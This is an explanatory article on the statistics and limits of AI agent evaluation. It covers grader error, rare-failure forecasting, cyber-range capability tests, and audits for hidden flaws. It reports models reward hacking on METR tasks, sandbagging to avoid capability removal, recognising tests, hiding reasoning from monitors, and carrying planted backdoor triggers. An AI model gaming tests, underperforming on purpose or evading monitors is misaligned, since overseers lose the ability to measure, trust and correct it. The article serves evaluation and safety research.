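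The estimate of 0.13 per cent depends heavily on the grader's specificity. If the specificity were 99.4 per cent, the corrected rate would be zero, and if it were 99.6 per cent, the rate would be 0.25 per cent. The retailer can only estimate the specificity, by having people label a calibration set and comparing their labels with the grader's. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that takes this uncertainty into account. With a calibration set of 1,000 correct decisions and 100 wrong ones, the interval runs from zero to about 0.8 per cent, which is too wide to support a claim about 0.1 per cent. Estimating the specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point would require people to label about 19,000 correct decisions, which is far more work than reading all 3,000 test results.

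The specificity of 99.5 per cent is also generous. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two review comments made a similar point, and the model's measured specificity was 96.8 per cent. A grader with that specificity would raise about 96 false alarms in 3,000 tests of a perfect agent.

Having people check only the flagged decisions takes much less work. Their checks remove the false alarms, so the bound only has to allow for missed failures. The chance that the staff confirm no failures in n tests is (1 − 0.8p)^n, and the bound becomes 3 / (0.8 × n). The retailer then needs about 3,750 tests instead of 3,000.

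This still depends on knowing the grader's sensitivity, which is hard to measure for a rare failure because there are few real examples. The retailer would probably have to invent some wrong refunds, and the grader may detect invented ones more often than real ones.

Sensitivity can also be far lower than 80 per cent. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their own company's agent, which takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand. In a batch of 100 test conversations, the automatic check flagged nothing, while a human reviewer confirmed 23 distinct defects. The Rogan-Gladen correction can't correct for these misses, because when the observed rate is zero, the corrected estimate is zero or less whatever the sensitivity.

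In a larger set of 220 conversations, the AI grader noted a suspected bug in 125, but none of these notes counted because the final check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. Many of the defects involved several turns, such as a confirmation that referred to an earlier offer. The company had deliberately generated difficult conversations, and results from one agent can't establish a typical figure for others. Still, a refund agent also holds long conversations about orders and money, so its owner should plant some known failures and check whether they reach the final report.

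Human graders miss defects too. When two people independently checked 80 of the coffee agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, but only 8 conversations were on both lists. Most of the disagreements arose because one of them had overlooked a real defect.

### Forecasting from a small test

A single pass-or-fail result doesn't show how often the agent would fail on the same request. A request it handled correctly might go wrong one time in 50 if the retailer sent it again, or one time in a billion. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to Llama-3.1-8B. The model's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the questions, but when they sampled 10,000 replies to each question, 74 per cent of the questions produced at least one harmful answer.

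Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these hidden differences to predict failures that a test is too small to contain. Their method starts from the *elicitation probability* of a request, which is the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour:

1. The tester estimates the elicitation probability p of every test request, either by sampling many replies or by calculating how likely the model is to produce one particular bad reply.
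2. The tester converts each p into a score, −log(−log p).
3. The tester takes the ten highest scores, plots each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high, and fits a straight line.
4. The tester extends the line to a share of one in n. The score at that point, converted back into a probability, is the forecast for the riskiest of n requests.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect a straight line.

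Suppose the retailer tests 1,000 requests. The riskiest one in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 10^−4, and the riskiest single request has one of 10^−3. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and on a straight line it shrinks by another quarter each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The forecast is therefore 10^−2.25, or about 0.6 per cent, for the riskiest of 10,000 requests, and 10^−0.95, or about 11 per cent, for the riskiest of 10 million. Some customer would then send a request that gets a wrong refund about one time in nine, although no request in the test did so more than one time in 1,000.

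Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on Claude models, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 per cent were within that margin and 34 per cent were too low. The margin is wide, since a forecast of 1 per cent would fall within it if the true probability was 9 per cent.

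The method assumes that the tests and the real traffic come from the same distribution, and that users don't change their requests in response to the model. It also needs far more data than a simple test. To measure a probability of 10^−4 by sampling, the retailer would have to send the same request tens of thousands of times. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by using the probabilities the model assigns to a fixed text, but an API customer sees at most a small part of those. The largest deployments they simulated were 1,000 times the size of the test, and going from 3,000 tests to 10 million requests would mean extrapolating further, to about 3,300 times.

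A newer study, Schwarzer and Niekum's *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), found larger errors. It applied the method to eleven open-weight models, using toxic prompts from a public collection of real chatbot conversations, to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. Every model's forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the size where each forecast did worst, the true probability was between 5 and 246 times the predicted one.

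Those figures come from forecasts based on only 44 prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues ever used. Forecasts based on 5,000 prompts were made for five other measures, such as the length of a reply or its toxicity rating, and were too high on average for four of them. So the retailer can't correct the method with a fixed safety margin, because it wouldn't know whether its own forecast was likely to be too high or too low.

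Schwarzer and Niekum trace the low forecasts partly to kinds of request that are too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in use. They also prove that two sets of requests can be nearly identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases. Their proof adds an average of two high-risk requests to a deployment of N requests. If N is 10 million, those two requests barely change any average, but they determine the worst case.

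Other researchers have made the estimation more efficient, mostly with access that a customer doesn't have. Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They alter the model's activations to make a version that misbehaves often, sample replies from it, and weight each bad reply by how much less likely the original model is to produce it. If the altered version gives a bad reply 10 per cent of the time, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to write those replies, the original's rate is 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. The method needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as plain testing, but it requires access to the model's weights.

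In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unaltered. They pause replies at intervals as the model writes them, and spend more of the sampling budget on those that seem to be heading towards a failure. They identify these replies from the model's internal representations. A vendor or an auditor with de facto white-box access could run either method on a closed model, but the retailer would have to take their word for the result.

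### Average rates and determined customers

Random tests can put an upper bound on the average failure rate over all requests. They provide very little information about the worst request, which a customer trying to get money they aren't owed will look for.

Suppose a phrase causes the agent to issue a wrong refund half the time, and one request in 10,000 contains it. The phrase adds only 0.005 percentage points to the failure rate, and 3,000 random tests have an 86 per cent chance of missing the problem. If someone then posts the phrase on a forum and it turns up in 1 per cent of requests, it alone causes a failure rate of 0.5 per cent, five times the retailer's limit, even though the agent has not changed.

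A customer can get a wrong refund without finding a good phrase, by repeating the same request. If the request has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a wrong refund each time, sending it 3,000 times gives a 95 per cent chance of at least one. The rule of three is based on the same calculation. Trying different wordings can be much faster, as the example from Angell and colleagues suggests.

More random tests would tighten the bound on the average without closing this gap, because a determined customer doesn't choose requests at random. The retailer can hire people or use software to search for damaging requests, and a wrong refund found this way proves that the weakness exists. But Jones and colleagues point out that such searches can turn up failures too rare to occur in practice and can miss real ones by trying the wrong kind of attack. The retailer therefore can't derive a failure rate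 from a search that finds nothing, however many requests were tried.

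## Why tests show what a model can do, not what it cannot

The third claim on the retailer's list is that the model cannot break into computer systems without human help. Few retailers have a practice network for it to attack, so this one has to rely on what specialists find.

Some specialists use *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 on a range that imitates a company's network. A full attack takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex never did.

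GPT-5.5's one success shows that it can carry out this attack without help under the test's conditions, even though it failed nine times. The range lacked the defensive software found on many real networks, which made the attack somewhat easier. The institute concluded only that the model may be able to attack small, weakly secured company networks once it has access to them. GPT-5.5 also failed on a second range, which imitates an industrial control system.

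The older models' failures prove much less. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 35 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row. By the bound in the last section, ten failures rule out only success rates above about 26 per cent. OpenAI gives a model 16 attempts at each scenario in its ranges and counts a pass if any attempt succeeds. GPT-5.3-Codex passed a scenario about evading a firewall, the newer GPT-5.4 failed it, and GPT-5.5 passed it again. GPT-5.4 may have lost the skill or had 16 unlucky attempts, and the pass-or-fail results alone don't show which.

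### The argument from failure

An evaluator who concludes that a model can't do something because it kept failing relies on five premises:

1. *Strong elicitation*: the prompts, tools and harness drew out the best performance the model can give.
2. *Enough budget*: the model had enough tokens, time and attempts.
3. *Full effort*: the model did not hold back.
4. *Valid tasks*: the tasks were solvable, the scoring was correct, and success required the ability in question.
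5. *No interference*: no refusal or filter stopped the model.

If all five premises hold, a model with the ability would have succeeded, so failure implies inability. If any of them is false, the failure may have another explanation, such as a poor harness or a small budget. Inferring ability from a success requires only the fourth premise, because neither of these problems can make an incapable model complete a 32-step attack.

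Suppose an evaluator is 95 per cent sure of each of the five premises and treats them as independent. The chance that all five hold is 0.95^5, or 77 per cent, which leaves a 23 per cent chance that the tests would miss an ability the model has. By Bayes' rule, even an endless run of failures then multiplies the odds that the model lacks the ability by only 1/0.23, or about 4.4. An evaluator who began at even odds would end at about 82 per cent. More failures in the same set-up would not raise that figure, because the same fault in the harness can hide the ability every time. The evaluator can raise it only by checking the premises.

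### Matching the harness to the claim

In its May 2026 guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI sorts evaluators' claims into three kinds, each of which needs a different harness.

| Claim | Suitable harness | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest set-up a capable user could reasonably be expected to use | Harness, tools, budget and cost, and why the set-up is a fair stand-in for that user |
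| Comparison: one model outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget for both, with a shared harness or a fixed set chosen beforehand | The shared set-up and its known limits |
| Safeguard performance: the protections withstand a certain attacker | The strongest credible attack within a stated budget | Which safeguards were on, how the evaluators attacked, and how much effort they could spend |

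A test result that supports one kind of claim can mislead when used to support another. Running two models in the same harness is a fair way to rank them, but if the harness lacks a feature that one model needs, that model's score understates what it can do. A model's refusals to attack a network are evidence only about its safeguards, not about its ability to carry out the attack.

Evaluators who want to measure skill therefore ask for a version that refuses less. For GPT-5.5, the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, each received both the launch version and one that refused fewer cybersecurity requests. In part of its testing, the American centre used the launch version until it refused, then switched to the other version.

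Strong elicitation also takes time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR staff first try out harnesses on a small set of practice tasks, then run the chosen one on a separate, larger set. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks. Some evaluators have less time. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), SecureBio, which tests models' biological skills, cut back its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and had four business days for it.

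OpenAI gives evaluators advice on elicitation and asks them to run at least one baseline in Codex, its own coding agent. This should help, because the vendor knows best how to get good work out of its model. But evaluators who follow the advice are partly relying on the vendor for the first premise, and would be wise to try some harnesses of their own.

### Scores that rise with the budget

OpenAI cites a test by the UK institute as an example of the second premise failing. Raising the budget on a cyber range from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. The GPT-5.5 system card reports that scores in the institute's later tests also kept rising up to the limits of 50 million tokens on short tasks and 100 million on the ranges. OpenAI advises evaluators to report such scores as lower bounds.

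In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the institute's McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) also ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far larger budgets than usual. They used simple techniques: allowing more tokens, compacting long conversations, and letting models submit up to 999 answers.

The effect of a larger token budget varied between tests. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points, but that average covers only 12 problems, and the gain differed a lot between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, scores rose by 11.9 points between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software test that evaluators already run with large budgets, nearly doubling the limit added only 0.3 points.

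The cybersecurity results bear on the retailer's claim. On 71 short hacking puzzles, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On a 32-step cyber range called The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. Of the other two, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had levelled off when it was already completing most of the steps, and the much older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped improving at a low level.

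Sonnet 4.5's flat curve is better evidence of inability than one low score, because it makes a lack of tokens a less likely explanation. But McFadyen and colleagues point out that a curve can also flatten because of a limit on turns, a time limit or poor handling of long conversations, so it isn't proof. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, tokens beyond the usual budget added almost nothing to scores, but scores rose by 14 points when the models were allowed to submit more answers after their first.

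Feedback also affects how well a model scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was correct and 9 points when they did not. An attacker often gets this kind of feedback, because it is usually clear whether a break-in has worked, even though an evaluator might think it unfair to tell a model when it has succeeded.

McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models make better use of large budgets, so if an evaluator keeps the same budget year after year, the scores may understate each generation's abilities by more than the last.

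When a model rarely succeeds, OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost of a success, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it works. If each attempt cost 100 dollars, a model that succeeds one time in ten would cost about 1,000 dollars per successful attack, which many criminals could afford. Irregular, a security company, found that GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 26 per cent on 11 long attack scenarios, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-5.4. The cost per success fell by a factor of 2.7.

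### How cheating changes a measurement

If the fourth premise fails, a test can understate or overstate a model's ability. If a task is impossible because a file is missing, even a capable model will fail it. If a model has seen the answer in training, or finds a bug in the scoring, it can pass without having the skill. OpenAI and others call exploiting such shortcuts *reward hacking*.

METR's best-known measurement is particularly sensitive to it. METR estimates a model's *50 per cent time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model should complete half the time:

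1. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For the rest it uses estimates.
2. It runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
3. Software and staff flag runs that may involve reward hacking, and several people review them and correct the scores.
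4. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success, p, falls as the human time, t, grows.

The curve has the form log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log(t). At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the horizon is the value of t at which log(t) = a/b. If b is small, success falls slowly as length increases, so a slight change in the scores can move the horizon a long way.

Suppose a model completes 80 per cent of two-hour tasks. On 16-hour tasks, it succeeds without cheating in 40 per cent of runs, cheats in 25 per cent and fails in 35 per cent. If METR counted cheating as failure, a curve through these two points would give a horizon of about 10 hours. If it counted cheating as success, the horizon would be about 86 hours. If it excluded the runs with cheating, the success rate on 16-hour tasks would be 40 out of 75 and the horizon about 20 hours.

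METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 changed in this way. According to OpenAI, METR's first pass would have given a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. METR's reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate without them was about 6 hours. METR added the model to its public list in April 2026.

The problem was much worse with GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June 2026. METR had API access to the final model, to a version it calls "railfree", which presumably lacked some safeguards, and to the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI also provided a Codex setup guide and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

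METR therefore calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The right treatment depends on what the model would have done if it had not cheated, which nobody observed. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success assumes it could. Discarding the runs avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

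METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. They depend on how METR treats cheating and how much of it METR detects, and METR thinks the prompts and task wording may affect how often a model cheats. The two higher figures are also far above 16 hours, and METR considers its tasks unreliable beyond that point. If METR caught nearly all the cheating, the 11.3-hour figure could serve as a cautious estimate of what the model can do without cheating, but even then it would not be an upper limit.

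Some of these "failures" may even count as successes when testing the retailer's third claim, because a model that finds and exploits a flaw in a test environment has shown a little of the skill that the retailer claims it lacks.

### Running out of hard tasks

An evaluator can find the upper limit of a model's ability only with tasks that the model fails. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could not be very confident where the model's limit lay. METR estimated the limit at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

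A test may also include very few relevant tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of METR's original task set, points out that only 14 tasks had an estimated length of one to four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 were improving. METR has since enlarged the set.

The UK institute has a related problem with its own time horizons for cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute's researchers said that removing the limit on tokens would raise success rates so much that they could no longer calculate horizons reliably. But with the limit in place, the horizons understate what an attacker who pays for more tokens could get from the same model.

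In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Models did worse on the judgment tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures may reflect a real weakness, but the same five premises apply to them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a post on METR's new results, still describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

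### When a model recognises the test

The third premise, full effort, is the hardest to check from outside. In experiments, models have *sandbagged*, meaning they deliberately did worse on a test than they could. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* lists sandbagging among GPT-5's deceptive tendencies and reports that the model sometimes underperformed to avoid having its capabilities removed, so that it could better achieve a long-term goal.

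To test for sandbagging, Apollo gives a model an incentive to do badly, such as information that a high score might lead the developer to remove the skill or block the model's release. Apollo then compares the model's scores with and without the incentive. A model that can do the task but scores much lower with the incentive is sandbagging.

GPT-5.5 passed, answering 99.6 per cent of the questions correctly in one of these tests, where it had an incentive to score below 50 per cent. But when Apollo read the model's reasoning, it found moderate or stronger signs in 52 per cent of the samples with the incentive that the model thought it was in a test of its alignment (its tendency to behave as its developers intend). The figure was 0 per cent in the comparison condition, so the incentive itself probably made the model suspect a test. Some of the reasoning referred to the test as a sandbagging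 evaluation.

This *evaluation awareness* matters because a test is valid only if the model behaves similarly outside it. A model that answers honestly whether or not it recognises a test would score 99.6 per cent, but so would a model that sandbags only when it believes the incentive is real, if it recognised every sample as a test. The score alone therefore does little to distinguish them.

The result still has some value. If the 99.6 per cent is an average over the same samples, the 48 per cent without clear signs of awareness must also have averaged at least 99 per cent, so recognition that shows up in the reasoning can't explain the whole result. Awareness could explain it only if the model also recognised the test in most of those samples but gave little or no sign of it.

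Apollo can't easily rule this out. Across its tests, 22.1 per cent of GPT-5.5's samples showed at least moderate signs of awareness, up from 17.3 per cent for an early version of GPT-5.4. The signs were less frequent in GPT-5.6 Sol. Forkast, a trade publication, quotes Apollo's warning that a decline could mean either that the model is less aware or that its awareness is "less visible to evaluators". Forkast concludes that the model has learned to hide its awareness, because it reasoned about its grading more often than its predecessor did. But that reasoning was in plain view, so it is weak evidence of hidden awareness.

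Even clear reasoning can be hard to interpret. OpenAI describes a model that developed elaborate reasoning about how testers would judge it. In some scenarios, the researchers could not easily tell whether the model thought it was being evaluated.

Awareness of being tested is a bigger problem for tests of how a model tends to behave than for tests of skill. A model that recognises a hacking puzzle as a test still has to solve it, so success is equally good evidence of skill. But a model can easily behave well just because it is being observed. Ivanov notes in a forum post that Apollo cited Claude Opus 4.6's strong evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the model's alignment. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote more generally, in an open statement quoted by NPR, that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching or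 controlling them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, was more optimistic. He told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks to pursue any very long-term goal.

### What reasoning traces add

Without the reasoning traces, Apollo would have had only GPT-5.5's near-perfect score and no sign that the model had recognised the test. Traces can also help an evaluator work out whether a model never found the right approach or found it and then stopped, and whether a solution was honest or a shortcut. OpenAI reports that automated monitors with access to a model's reasoning were substantially more informative than those with access only to its actions.

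However, a model's reasoning trace may not include everything that influenced its answer. An admission of sandbagging in a trace is strong evidence that the model sandbagged, but the absence of one is weaker evidence that it didn't. The more easily the model can leave such things out, the weaker that evidence is.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with GPT-6 Astra, reported that Astra has more control over its reasoning text than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests where OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, Astra could underperform on evaluations without being caught. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the full system card as describing a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can read the model's reasoning.

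OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. A few clear successes are enough to establish a capability, so the findings show that Astra can hide sandbagging, but not that it does so unprompted. In other tests, OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, and found no sign of hidden messages in its reasoning. Still, when Astra fails a task, a reasoning trace with no sign of sandbagging is now weaker evidence that the model was trying.

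METR had anticipated something like this in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's open cheating reassuring in one respect, since OpenAI had noticed and reported such behaviour and would probably notice something worse. It also approved of OpenAI's policy of not training against the model's reasoning text, because penalising what a model writes there can teach it to conceal its intentions. If a later model showed far less bad behaviour, METR could become more worried, because the model might only have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ruling this out requires deep access to the vendor's internal systems, which traditional pre-release tests do not provide.

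### Reporting that a model failed

Evaluators and vendors still have to decide whether a model is below some threshold, and they rarely base that decision on one score. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, even though it had no time-horizon estimate it trusted. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The judgment is reasonable, but it depends partly on the vendor's data and assumes that no model has jumped far above the trend.

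OpenAI had better evidence when it decided that GPT-5.5 fell short of Critical, the highest level of cybersecurity risk in its safety framework. It ran the model for days at a time against real, widely used software. GPT-5.5 found promising flaws but never turned one into a complete working attack on its own. According to OpenAI, the main obstacle was the model's judgment about which flaws to pursue and how to develop them. A failure is more convincing evidence of inability when evaluators know where the model got stuck than when they have only a score of zero, and the next evaluator then knows what kind of help to build into the harness.

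Some evaluations do not try to establish whether a model meets a threshold. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 over ten business days, it said its aim was to gather evidence about AI research, not to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

Because some doubt always remains, the European Union's code of practice calls for vendors to leave a safety margin when they decide which risks to accept. Apollo Research (2026) notes that the code also requires elicitation methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging.

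If the retailer's agent runs on GPT-5.5, the third claim is already doubtful, because that model once completed a simulated break-in without help. If it runs on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own rating of the model as Critical contradicts the claim. For a weaker model with no known success, an evaluator could honestly sign a narrower statement. It could say that a version with reduced refusals failed this range in all ten attempts, using the best of several harnesses and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It could add that the model's progress levelled off well before that limit, and that reviewers who read its reasoning found no sign that it was holding back. That statement would still be true if someone with a better harness showed the following week that the model was more capable.

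## Whether queries alone can find hidden flaws

The retailer's fourth claim is that the model behind its refund agent has no hidden conditional behaviour. Such a *hidden flaw* appears only when a trigger unknown to the tester is present. The trigger could be an odd phrase, a date or a type of customer. Someone at the vendor could plant the flaw during training, an outsider could plant it by poisoning web pages that the vendor later trains on, or it could arise by accident.

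Some failures are rare but turn up by chance among ordinary requests, so a longer test gives a better estimate of their rate. A hidden flaw may instead occur every time a particular trigger is present and never otherwise, so a test reveals it only if the tester happens to include that trigger.

### The number of possible triggers

Suppose the trigger is a sequence of three particular words in an order note. A vocabulary of 20,000 common words allows 20,000³, or 8 trillion, such sequences. If the retailer puts one random sequence into each of 3,000 test requests, its chance of including the trigger is about one in 2.7 billion. A 95 per cent chance would take about 24 trillion requests, which would cost 24 billion dollars at a tenth of a cent each. Packing 100 sequences into every note would reduce that to 240 billion requests, but adding a fourth word to the trigger would multiply the number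 of requests by 20,000.

A flawed model would be almost as likely as a sound one to pass those 3,000 tests, so passing them barely changes the probability that a model is flawed.

Testers are much more likely to find a hidden flaw when they can guess what kind of condition triggers it. If an AI agent approves any refund for a customer who claims to work for the vendor, a tester who thinks to make that claim needs only a few requests to find the flaw. The question is whether an auditor who can only query the model can guess the right condition, or needs to see the model's weights or training data.

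### Five premises and O'Neil's objections

Casper and colleagues give five reasons why queries are not enough for a rigorous audit. Cathy O'Neil, whose company does black-box audits of algorithms, answered each of them on her blog, mathbabe, in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024).

Casper and colleagues argue that there are too many possible inputs to try them all, so auditors have to guess which ones are relevant. This has proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and backdoors (behaviour tied to a planted trigger). O'Neil replies that she doesn't have to guess, because she uses all the historical data she can get on how a system treated actual people. This works well for the harms she looks for, such as a healthcare algorithm that treats black patients badly, because those harms are already in the records. But historical data contains no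 trace of a backdoor whose trigger nobody has used, and a newly released model has no such data.

Another premise is that black-box results can mislead. A system can pass statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the tests can change the system's behaviour on those cases without removing the flaw. O'Neil would use a battery of tests and accept any reasoning as long as the system consistently passes. That makes sense if the tests resemble the cases that matter. But a model with a hidden flaw also passes consistently until a request contains the trigger, so a larger battery helps only if one of its tests includes that trigger.

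O'Neil accepts the other three premises as facts but doesn't think they count against an audit. Casper and colleagues point out that an outsider can't study a system's parts separately, such as the model without its filters. O'Neil thinks auditors should decide whether something is going wrong and leave finding where to the people who fix it. This is mostly right for a retailer that only uses the whole system. But if only a filter suppresses a flaw, an audit of the whole system won't show what will happen when the vendor changes the filter.

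They also disagree about explanations. Casper and colleagues say that black-box methods of explaining a decision often identify the wrong cause, and that language models' justifications tend not to match their reasoning. O'Neil agrees that these explanations are unreliable, but thinks explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense, so auditors should test for harm instead. The best reply is that an auditor can use what they find inside the model as a lead without accepting it as an explanation. If the refund agent's activations suggest that it treats some group of customers differently, the auditor can write requests from that group and check how the agent responds.

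The last premise is that queries reveal little about how to repair a flaw. O'Neil answers that repairs are not an auditor's job, and that someone paid to fix problems has a reason to look for fixable ones. She is right to worry about independence, but somebody still has to check that the repair worked. According to Casper and colleagues, training a model on the examples that went wrong can leave the underlying problem in place. The model will then pass when an auditor retests it on those examples, even if the problem remains.

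Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different kinds of audit in mind. O'Neil looks for harm that is already happening, and records and queries may well be enough to find it. The retailer's fourth claim is about harm that may not have happened yet.

Casper and colleagues also argue that access to a model's internals can provide evidence that a flaw is absent, whereas a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything without further assumptions. Their example is a model that might pander to users' politics. If a classifier could not tell from the model's internal representations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than a collection of even-handed replies. They concede that these methods are imperfect and that nobody has worked out how to analyse a large model thoroughly. Experiments are therefore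 needed to show whether access to the weights helps in practice.

### Auditing games

In an *auditing game*, one group trains a model with a secret flaw and other people try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran a well-known one in March 2025 with four teams, who had different levels of access to the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit faults in how its training rewarded it. The result shows that people can find a deliberately concealed objective, but it is weak evidence about the value of each level of access, because there were only four teams and each had different members.

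*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a harder contest. A red team of three or four people prepared models, some of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests, and a blue team of similar size had to identify them. To win outright, the blue team had to assign every sandbagging model at least a 90 per cent probability of sandbagging and every honest model at most 50 per cent, and support each accusation with evidence that the referee found reasonably clear. The 50 per cent limit matters because an auditor could otherwise catch every sandbagger by accusing every model. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

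Experiments with smaller secrets help explain when looking inside a model works. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The researchers used a *logit lens*, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into the token probabilities the model would produce if it stopped there. While one model gave hints about "smile", the probability of that word peaked around layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote it.

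An auditor who inspects a model's activations has to do so while the model is using the secret. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), white-box methods beat plain questioning, but they did worse than black-box attacks in tests that asked for the secret directly. A model can refuse a direct question without using the secret in its internal computation, so on many attempts its activations contained no trace of the secret.

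### Fifty-six models with known flaws

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare auditing methods on many flaws at once. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation. Others appear only under certain conditions, as in a model that is sceptical of AI regulation only when it discusses specific laws.

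They built and tested the models as follows:

1. They trained each model either on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or on documents that describe it.
2. They trained it not to confess, either by having it imitate evasive replies or by also penalising confessions.
3. An investigator agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, chatted with the model. In most conditions it also had one additional auditing tool.
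4. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model judged whether any of them was right.
5. They repeated the investigation 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| What the investigator had | Access it needs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus text completion: the target continues raw text outside the chat format | Black-box | 34.5–35.0%, or 58.0% with a helper model |
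| Chat, plus user sampling: the target writes the user's next message | Black-box | 34.5–35.0%, or 53.2% with a helper model |
| Chat, plus prefilling: the agent writes the start of the target's reply | Black-box | 34.5–35.0%, or 51.6% with a helper model |
| Chat, plus honesty steering: a change to the activations meant to make replies more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

The helper model writes a varied set of prompts for the tool and returns all the results. Without the helper, the investigator often used the tools badly or ignored them. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

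In one example of a trigger, a model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this through chat, and none of the white-box tools helped. With a helper and user sampling, in which the model writes a user's message, the investigator succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had been trained. The model tended to invent users from Anthropic because its training had contained so many of them. The investigator then tried claiming to work for different AI companies and noticed the favouritism.

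White-box tools did best on the easiest models, those trained on documents and on imitating evasive replies. On these models, the five white-box tools had an average success rate of 46.9 per cent, compared with 40.2 per cent for chat alone. Even where white-box tools helped, the best black-box tools helped more. On models whose training had penalised confessions, the investigator did slightly worse with white-box tools.

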